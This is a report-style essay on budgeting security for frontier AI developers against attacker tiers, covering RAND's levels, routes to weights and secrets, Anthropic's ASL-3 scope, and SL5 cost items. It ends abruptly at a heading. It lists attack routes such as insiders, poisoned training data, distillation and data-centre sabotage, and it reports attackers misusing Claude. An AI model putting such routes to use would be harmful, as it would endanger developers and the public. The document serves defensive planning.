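# Estimating the cost of security for frontier AI developers under adversary scenarios

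## What developers protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models are expensive to train and dangerous in some hands, so these companies spend money and staff time on keeping attackers out. Estimating how much they should spend is harder than it is for most businesses. A frontier developer has very few past thefts on which to base an estimate. It does not know when the next attack will come, or whether the attacker will be a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service. Few developers publish their security budgets, so one company can learn little from another's spending. An estimate therefore has to start with what the company holds that attackers would want, and what they could do to get it.

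### What there is to attack

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they combine the data, computing and methods that went into training. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights themselves may reveal) and enough computing to run it, at less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so moving a copy takes time and a watchful network team has a chance to notice.

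Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how that would help a rival train a comparable model, are far less bulky than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, that some fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. They are spread across documents, laptops and employees' memories throughout the company. They can also be worth more than any one model, because a stolen training method improves every later model the thief builds, while stolen weights let the thief use the model as it stands. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

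OpenAI staff working on the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site that summarised a July 2025 Financial Times report.

Training data and code rank lower in most accounts. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, so they never had sole control of it. Code matters more than data, mainly because it contains many of the secrets.

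The last asset is access to the running model. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. An attacker can sign up as a customer instead of breaking in, then ask the model for help with something harmful. The attacker can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them to copy its abilities, which is called distillation.

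### Theft, misuse and sabotage

These assets are open to three kinds of harm, and each needs a separate cost estimate. Theft is the most familiar. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) ranks two consequences of weight theft above the loss of expensive property. The thief can remove the safety training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

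Misuse is the harmful use of a deployed model, and safeguards are the measures meant to stop it. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026. They include cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons work and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic also accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. This kind of copying, called distillation, does damage similar to theft but happens through customer access, and a budget has to include it under some category.

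The distinction affects cost because protection against one harm often does nothing to prevent the other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates containment measures, which keep a model from being stolen or copying itself out, from deployment measures such as filters and usage monitoring. A paying customer can still misuse a model that is secured against theft, and a thief who runs the weights elsewhere avoids the filters on the developer's servers.

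Sabotage damages a developer's assets without copying them. In April 2025 TIME's *Exclusive Report* described work on data centre vulnerabilities by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone claimed that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. It redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Thiergart is more concerned with slow, hidden sabotage, in which an attacker tampers with training data or the model and the developer spends months on a system that underperforms for no visible reason.

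### RAND's two scales

Most discussions of potential attackers use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. It sorts operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives each tier a rough upper limit.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
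| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
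| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budget ceiling also rises unevenly from one tier to the next, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. A $50 million operation therefore exceeds OC4 and falls in OC5, the same tier as a $1 billion operation.

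RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same tier as a criminal syndicate because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The budgets can be misleading for states, because states maintain and reuse their tools and infrastructure. One more attack therefore costs a state much less than the same attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

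The second scale grades defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is designed to stop the attacker tier of the same number and includes everything in the levels below it.

- SL1 adds the basics that any firm can buy: multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates and some security training for new staff.
- SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and brings in outside reviewers.
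- SL3 treats employees as possible attackers, so fewer people may touch the weights, they work through software that resists copying, and sensitive steps need more than one person's approval.
- SL4 isolates the stored weights and moves protection into hardware, for instance with a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines.
- SL5 adds network isolation strict enough to hold off the most capable states, partly through measures that were not yet feasible in 2024.

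A system at SL1 to SL4 is defined as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND's pre-publication draft, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, used "likely" for SL5 too. None of the definitions gives a percentage, so a security level can't be converted into a probability of theft.

RAND gives rough odds for single attack techniques. It estimates that an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and that a top state has a more than 80 per cent chance. But those odds assume a victim with roughly SL1 protection, and success means one useful step towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. The evidence is weakest for OC4 and OC5, the attackers who are most expensive to stop, and the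 experts RAND consulted agreed much less about them than about the lower tiers.

RAND's scale addresses theft of weights. RAND deliberately excluded misuse through legitimate access and attacks on a model's integrity or availability, which include most kinds of sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets in 2026, and a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

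RAND offers the security levels as benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and lists measures without pricing them. It comes closest to estimating cost when it describes the burden on those who guard secrets, which is slight at levels 1 and 2, noticeable at level 3, and heavy enough at levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation works.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

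On Friday 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" in remarks reprinted by the Free Press Journal (2026), and SL3 is itself well below the level needed to defend against a state like China. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that anyone had stolen a model.

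Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by the press. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Anthropic agreed that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and called this a matter of national security for which industry and government had to share responsibility. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and set strict limits on the use of its development computers, the Israeli news site ynet reported.

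Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, reviews the report's appendix on weight security. The protections described there are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. It listed ten controls, including caps on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, but redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

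The August report and the December rating are fairly consistent. RAND counts insiders in OC3, so a developer that leaves the more sophisticated ones out of scope probably falls slightly short of SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that estimate and the later assessments are right, the two companies gained perhaps one level in eighteen months, though the estimate was informal and the basis of the later assessments is not public.

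Anthropic expects security to get harder for three reasons. Its computing is spreading across providers whose security varies, and better models help attackers faster than they help defenders. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as a developer tightens its checks on customers and its defences against distillation. Spending to prevent misuse can therefore raise the risk of theft, which complicates budgeting.

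### Three cost terms and an invented company

Real budgets are mostly secret, so this report uses an example developer with invented numbers. It has 4,000 staff who each cost $500,000 a year, spends $20 billion a year on computing, and would lose $10 billion if somebody stole its best model. Its payroll is $2 billion a year, a tenth of its computing bill.

Direct cost is money spent on buildings, equipment, computing, staff and services for security. If the example developer hires 100 people to check every request for access to its weights, the direct cost is 100 × $500,000, or $50 million a year.

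Cost of delay is the value lost when security measures postpone or slow research, training or release. Anthropic's six weeks count as this kind of cost. Suppose the new checks delay one of the example developer's training runs by a week, leaving a quarter of the company's computing idle. A week of all its computing costs $20 billion ÷ 52, or about $385 million, so leaving a quarter of it idle for a week costs about $96 million.

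Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the example developer has a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year, and the theft would cause a $10 billion loss, its expected loss for the year is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. If the checks halve that chance, they reduce the expected loss by $100 million a year.

The checks are worthwhile if only direct costs count, because they cost $50 million and reduce expected loss by $100 million. Including the idle week raises the cost to $146 million, which is more than the reduction in expected loss. The checks could still be worthwhile if the calculation included harm to other people, because the $10 billion covers only the company's own loss, and RAND gives public safety as one reason to protect weights.

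The 2 per cent probability matters as much as any other number in this calculation and has the least evidence behind it. It depends on who attacks, with what resources and access, for what purpose and over what period. An adversary scenario is a stated set of assumptions on those points. Replacing an OC3 attacker with an OC4 one could change the probability by a far larger factor than any plausible error in the salary bill.

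## Adversary scenarios as the basis of a budget

A security team can't price a defence until its adversary scenario specifies the actor, its resources, its starting access, its aim and the period. Each of these five parts changes what the team has to buy. "Protect the weights from criminals" specifies only the actor. The example developer could instead write that ten experienced criminal hackers with $1 million, their own attack infrastructure and no inside access will try to copy and sell its best model within six months. The people, money and access come from OC3, the third of RAND's five attacker tiers, but the developer has to add the aim and an exact period.

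The period in an adversary scenario helps determine how strict a security measure must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and that the hackers go unnoticed for the full six months. They can steal all the weights by taking about 11 gigabytes a day, so a cap on outgoing data stops them only if it keeps unexplained traffic below that rate. Against an intelligence service with three years, the cap has to be under 2 gigabytes a day, which is much harder for the developer to work with.

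An adversary scenario commits a company to stopping certain attackers if they come. Unlike a forecast, it does not include the likelihood of an attack, which someone has to estimate separately before calculating an expected loss. A scenario also differs from a worst case, which no finite budget can meet because it sets no limit on the attacker. An intelligence report describes what real groups have and seem to want, while a scenario is a decision about which of those groups to spend money resisting.

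### From an attacker to a list of measures

In its 2024 work on model weights, RAND published a method for making that decision usable. The method begins with a list of 38 routes, in nine groups, by which someone could reach the weights. A route qualified if RAND found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The routes range from guessed passwords and out-of-date software to bribery, spies who apply for jobs, and a military takeover of the building.

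RAND then scored every route for every attacker tier from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), where a higher score means that an attack is more likely to succeed. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, showed them tentative scores, and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so the scores are a rough summary of expert opinion, not measurements.

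Each score covers a single operation against a company with only SL1 protection. The weakness has to exist, and the attacker has to be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk. The score is for whichever member of the tier is best at that route. At OC3 that may be a crime syndicate for one route and a disgruntled employee for another, so the OC3 scores together describe an attacker stronger than either. A developer that uses them for a budget would do better to write two OC3 scenarios, one for the syndicate and one for the employee.

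RAND first assigned each measure against a given route to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that route. Eight of the 38 routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. If the example developer's scenario stops at OC3, it can leave out those eight and budget for defences against at most 30. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts, because measures interact and any of them can fail. At SL3, for instance, it calls for two independent layers of security that are not aimed at any particular route.

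Some routes and the measures that bear on them look like this:

| Route | Measures | Level where they first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed passwords | Multifactor login, then hardware keys for sensitive steps | SL1, SL2 |
| Stray copies of the weights on weaker machines | Storage on servers only, with a record of every copy | SL2 |
| A bribed or hostile employee | Approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, software that resists copying | SL3 |
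| Devices planted in a data centre | Routine sweeps of the premises | SL3 |
| Signals that equipment leaks into the air | Storage shielded against eavesdropping, no other devices nearby | SL4 |

The cut-off at a score of 1 takes no account of how many attempts attackers will make, and this weakness matters for budgets. A score of 1 means low feasibility for one operation, but RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the total chance of success. If each attempt had, say, a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would give the attackers a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A scenario therefore needs to state the number of attempts in its period.

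The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital break-ins. They disagreed about physical access, supply chains and human spying, and especially about leaked signals and whether attackers hold large stocks of unknown software flaws. An OC4 budget depends heavily on these disputed routes, so it makes sense to state it as a range. If anything, the scores may be too low, because most state operations stay hidden for years and RAND's list can include only routes that somebody has noticed.

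### How algorithmic secrets change the list

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic secrets and identified 44 routes. They added six specific to secrets and split, merged and dropped some of the old ones.

| Group of routes | To model weights (2024) | To algorithmic secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital break-ins (four groups together) | 15 | 10 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 5 |
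| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |

The totals depend on how finely one divides the routes, so they are a poor measure of the amount of risk. They are consistent with the views of the experts at RAND's workshop, whose top concern was human intelligence. Four of the six new routes need no hacking: former employees, people who draw secrets out in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder. The other two are surveillance from inside the building and poisoned training data that makes a deployed model reveal what it learned.

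The experts considered several attack routes feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These routes succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

The measures change too, because a cap on outgoing data does not protect a method that fits in a few lines of code. The replacement is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of anything. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 adds named compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, level 4 separates the compartments by encryption, and level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Exit procedures for departing staff begin at level 2, and a ban on personal devices for AI research begins at level 3.

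These measures are in addition to those for weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to build it. Experts disagree about how many of them a company needs. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Part of this disagreement is probably about which attacker to plan for, and a written scenario would at least make that explicit.

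### The design basis threat

Nuclear security planners have used written attack scenarios since at least the early 1980s. The official description of the attack a site must withstand is called a design basis threat. The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, keeps its version classified, but *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how it works. The threat document sets the size and abilities of the attacking force, and a companion list covers weapons and tactics. The contractors who run the sites must supply enough guards and equipment to defeat that force. They test their defences with computer models and mock assaults, and each site's security plan records how much risk the contractor and the department accept.

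The department bases this document on a separate intelligence estimate, the Postulated Threat, which leaves decisions about security requirements to policy officials. The intelligence is therefore separate from the scenario, at least formally.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials realised that the 1999 version was obsolete. Replacing it took 21 months, and until May 2003 the sites officially had to defend only against the attacker described in the 1999 version. The intelligence estimate arrived nine months late, partly because the agencies argued over how large a force to assume and how much it would cost to defend against. The department then circulated successive drafts to its offices and contractors for comment.

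In the meantime, higher alert levels cost each site an estimated $18,000 to $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly on guards' overtime, or $0.9 million to $10.4 million over a full year. One site had to put off buying weapons that could stop armoured vehicles because it had spent the money on the alert. Permanent changes cost far more, with some sites estimating that it would take $30 million to $200 million to keep attackers from ever reaching the material. A review listed more than 80 improvements that would together cost more than $2 billion over five or six years. For comparison, the two branches of the department that run these sites expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security in fiscal 2004.

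In April 2004 the department still had no official estimate of the total cost of defending against the new scenario. It had requested $134 million towards this for fiscal 2005, but its officials thought the figures behind the request were poor because most sites had not finished assessing their weaknesses. The estimates also left out the cost of closing buildings and moving nuclear material, which fell outside the security programme. GAO's June 2004 testimony *Nuclear Security* called for a multiyear plan that included both. A frontier developer could similarly leave out part of its security costs if it counts new locks and guards under security but the redesign of its computing clusters under engineering.

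The schedule slipped as well. The department wanted every site to comply by the end of fiscal 2006, but some sites expected to need up to five years. It then revised the scenario again in 2004 and 2005 and issued new guidance as late as 2007, according to a GAO follow-up, so the requirements changed before some sites could meet them. The watchdog group POGO, citing an unreleased GAO briefing, reported that the department had fallen behind on the 2005 version and that upgrades could cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By then the department had dropped its slow review process and let the Deputy Secretary issue new versions by directive.

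Money also shaped the scenario. Some officials called the 2003 document the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford. Its attacking force was larger than in the 1999 version, but for most sites it was well below the intelligence estimate. Sites that held nuclear material but no complete weapons had to prepare for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. The department replied that the intelligence estimate described the worst case worldwide over ten years, while the department was planning for five years inside the United States. GAO pointed out that the 2003 intelligence estimate no longer distinguished between attacks at home and abroad.

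When money is short, a developer can reasonably plan for less than the worst credible attacker. But if it chooses the scenario to fit the budget without saying so, a site can pass its own tests while the remaining risk goes unrecorded. The developer can guard against this by recording both the worst attacker it considers credible and the attacker its spending is meant to stop.

### Attackers outside Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

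Anthropic's security standard for its stronger models is a good test of the idea because it specifies which attackers it excludes. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard, ASL-3, which the company first applied in May 2025 to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target.

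The standard's scope excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic left out the states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a well-resourced state's ability to do harm. The danger behind ASL-3 is that a model could help people with a basic science education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument is coherent, but it covers only the aim of making such weapons. A state might also steal the model to speed up its own AI industry or to run cyberattacks, and after a theft it could lose control of the copy to somebody less capable. A scenario with either of those aims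 would bring the same state back into scope.

In its policy, Anthropic gives no separate reason for leaving out insiders with access and promises only to strengthen the protections as it prepares for higher levels. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies' safety plans, calls this exception dubious. The exception probably covers many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains that person's access, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The blog adds that Anthropic made the exception at the last minute, and guesses that it did so because it could not meet the older wording. The point about hacked employees is sound, and RAND likewise treats defences against insiders as defences against intruders who pose as them.

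A scenario that excludes employees who can request access to the weights leaves the risk they pose out of the budget, and that risk can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the example developer's 4,000 employees can request access, and that each has a one in a thousand chance per year of deciding to steal the weights or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such event in a year is then about 18 per cent. If only 50 people can request access, it falls to about 5 per cent.

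Anthropic still applies controls to the 200. Anyone who wants access to its weights has to log in with a physical key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. One hijacked account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. The exclusion means that the company did not claim these controls would stop a determined insider, which is more honest than a standard that names no attackers. When the blog AI Lab Watch reviewed OpenAI's "High" security standard, it complained that OpenAI had not specified which attackers the standard was meant to stop.

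The wording above comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy. Fifteen months later, the company's August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers. Anthropic's models had become much more capable by then, which probably weakens the argument that a state would gain little from stealing one. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies publish the level of security they would consider right if they had no competitors, and admit where they fall short of it. This would document the same kind of gap that the Department of Energy's critics found between its intelligence estimate and its scenario.

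### How long a scenario stays valid

RAND defines each tier of attacker by its people, time and money. What an attacker can do with those resources changes over time, and AI is now changing it quickly. RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024, so a budget based on them can underestimate what attackers in the same tier can do later.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured part of this change in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model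 released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

One long run on that network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for 21 runs with GLM-5.2. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 a run but did not get as far. The test favors the attacker, who starts inside the network and faces no active defenders, so these amounts would not pay for a break-in at a frontier developer.

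The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It rated the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, but significantly below those of the strongest closed American models. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks, based on the newer GLM-5.3. It also includes a finding from 29 October that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received the update. RAND's measures at SL1 to SL3 call for increasingly frequent software updates, but no update schedule protects against attacks that arrive before the update.

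The hacking tasks that AI models can complete are also getting longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the best models in its comparison succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts a little over three hours. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. At this pace, it would grow about fourfold in a year and thirteenfold in the 21 months that the Department of Energy needed to rewrite its scenario. The length also depends on how much computing the attacker buys. When one model was given a larger computing allowance on the tasks it had failed, its result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

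These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often to review a budget's scenarios. Let L be the number of months between an ability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in a model that anyone can download, D the months a developer needs to fund and install a new defence, and R the months between reviews. In the worst case, the ability first appears in a closed model the day after a review, so the developer notices it R months later and needs D more months to respond. The defence is then ready in time only if R + D is no more than L.

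If L is six months, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, and D is three, the developer has to review its scenarios every three months. If L is four months, AISI's lowest figure, the interval falls to one month. Quarterly reviews therefore look like a sensible minimum, with an extra review whenever a new model does markedly better on cyber tests. AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, so the developer also needs to check L at each review.

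In a short review, the security team can check which attackers are now able to use each digital route on RAND's list, and update the cost of the security measures for any route where this has changed. Routes such as planted devices or armed break-ins depend less on AI, so reviewing them once a year is probably enough.

The calculation leaves out attackers who don't wait for open-weight models. L is zero for someone who can get past a closed model's safeguards. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the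 Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from this that such abilities can no longer be kept in friendly hands.

The formula also fails for slow projects. If a defence takes six months or more to build and L is six months, no review schedule is frequent enough. According to AI Lab Watch, which relies on conversations with security specialists, reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, attackers' AI tools will handle tasks about 18 times longer by the end of a two-year project. The budget for such a project has to be based on the attackers expected when the defence comes into use.

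## What security measures cost to build and run

Once a developer has an adversary scenario and a list of measures, it can price each measure and add up the results, which cost engineers call a bottom-up estimate. For the most demanding scenarios, much of the list already exists in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for holding off the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The draft contains no prices, so a developer has to find those elsewhere.

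### From a list to a total

Each line of the estimate multiplies a quantity by a unit cost. Some quantities follow directly from the draft. Traffic between two secure sites has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, and each end of the link needs its own pair. Three sites, each linked to the other two, therefore need at least 12 devices. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in a secured area at all times. Covering both posts around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, or about ten people each working 1,750 hours.

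The table applies this to one secured hall at the example developer. The hall has 500 server racks and six entrances. All the unit costs except the salary are invented.

| Item | Quantity | One-off cost each | Yearly cost each | One-off total | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded rack enclosures | 500 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $50 million | $1 million |
| Double-door entry vestibules | 6 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
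| Network encryption devices | 12 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0.6 million | $0.12 million |
| People to cover two posts | 10 | none | $500,000 | none | $5 million |
| Total | | | | $52.1 million | $6.4 million |

One-off costs must be converted into yearly ones before the two can be added. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre does this by multiplying one-off costs by r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. A 15-year life at 10 per cent gives a factor of 0.13, which is also the factor Epoch AI uses for buildings. It uses 0.24 for servers, which have shorter lives. At 0.13, the $52.1 million becomes $6.8 million a year, which brings the hall's total cost to $13.2 million a year. If each new generation of servers needed new enclosures, the higher factor would apply to the enclosures and the hall would cost $18.7 million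 a year.

The price of the enclosures is the least certain number in the table. If it is between $50,000 and $300,000, the yearly total is between about $10 million and $26 million. Adding a 30 per cent contingency for any items left off the list raises that range to about $13 million to $34 million.

Adding up all the low prices, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the range of the total if the errors are independent. If three budget items are each uncertain by $30 million, their total is uncertain by about $52 million (30 × √3), not $90 million. But errors in security estimates often have a common cause. Requiring stronger shielding, for example, would raise the cost of racks, walls and power filters together, so the wider range is safer to give to a board.

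Shared costs are easy to count more than once. The vestibules protect the network, the weights and the chips, so an estimate that prices security for each separately could include the same doors three times. Guards also protect laptops and people. Under a US government reporting form, which appears on the CIA's website as CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates*, an agency counts a resource if at least 51 per cent of it goes to protecting classified information, and leaves out general protection of property and staff. The rule is simple, but it would count none of ten guards who each spend 40 per cent of their time on the weights, even though together they do the work of four full-time guards. A developer with decent time records would do better to charge 40 per cent of the guards' cost to the weights and the rest to other budgets.

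### What a developer would have to buy for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues limited their first draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. An estimate that covers only that draft is a minimum, because most of the controls in existing high-security standards would add to the cost.

| Requirement | Main cost line | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | A separate internal network, with its own offices, encryption devices and alarmed cable ducts | Whether any long-distance link can withstand a top state |
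| Enclaves for weights | Separate space, hardware that caps outgoing data, and staff to test and sign all code | Whether isolation takes a separate rack, room or building |
| Shielded facilities | Extra construction cost per square metre and an enclosure for each rack | How much of the US standard for secret facilities applies, and how much shielding the racks need |
| Vetted staff | Screenings per year, plus monitoring and escorts | Whether private vetting is enough without government help |
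| Checked suppliers | Hardware inspection and the screening of outside data | Whether anyone can reliably detect data planted by an attacker |
| Accelerator security | Design work with chip makers and any increase in the price of chips | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |

The developer builds, trains and internally runs its models on the isolated network, which has no connection to the outside world. Researchers can use it from an office in another city, but only from a room that meets the same physical standard as the data centre, so part of the cost depends on the number of desks. If 1,000 of the example developer's staff need such a desk, at 10 square metres each, and secure construction adds $5,000 per square metre (an invented figure), the offices add $50 million to the cost.

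Those desks also affect the cost of vetting. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with the top level for people who have custody of the weights. But only staff at that level may enter a secured area without an escort, and every access point to the network is in a secured area. If the rule were applied literally, all 1,000 people would need either the most thorough vetting or a constant escort. If 200 of them were custodians and one escort could watch five of the others, the developer would need 160 escorts, at $80 million a year. Thiergart and colleagues may not have intended this, and a cost estimate is a good way to find such problems before anyone builds to the standard.

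Vetting is also a recurring cost. The draft calls for repeat checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. With 1,000 staff at the highest level and 3,000 at the lowest, the example developer would run about 2,900 screenings a year. A company can't do everything a government clearance investigation does, and state laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its employees.

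Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in enclaves, which are smaller networks with stricter rules. Each enclave stays within one facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. All code needs testing and a digital signature before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. The direct cost is mainly that of paying the staff who do the testing. Lost research time is counted separately.

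The building requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier without windows, and shielding must block the radio signals that equipment gives off. Depending on how the material is stored, someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, and the shorter time probably means keeping guards on site. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. The draft doesn't settle whether a weaker specification would be enough, so the price range in the hall example is wide.

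For suppliers, the draft calls for an inventory, continuous assessment, and inspection of critical parts with techniques such as X-rays. Outside data is harder to check, and it stays in a staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed what the software flags. If the example developer brings in a million files a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, or roughly ten reviewers each working a full shift. The draft allows a developer to review only a sample, which cuts the cost, but the screening software can't yet stop a sophisticated attacker.

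Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, may be the hardest item to price. The draft requires them to block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt data passing between chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. A manufacturer has to build in these features before it sends the design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the host's processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. A developer could close this last gap itself by running only programs it has checked for such leaks, though this gives its engineers more work. It would still need the manufacturer for memory isolation and tamper protection.

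### RAND's narrower design

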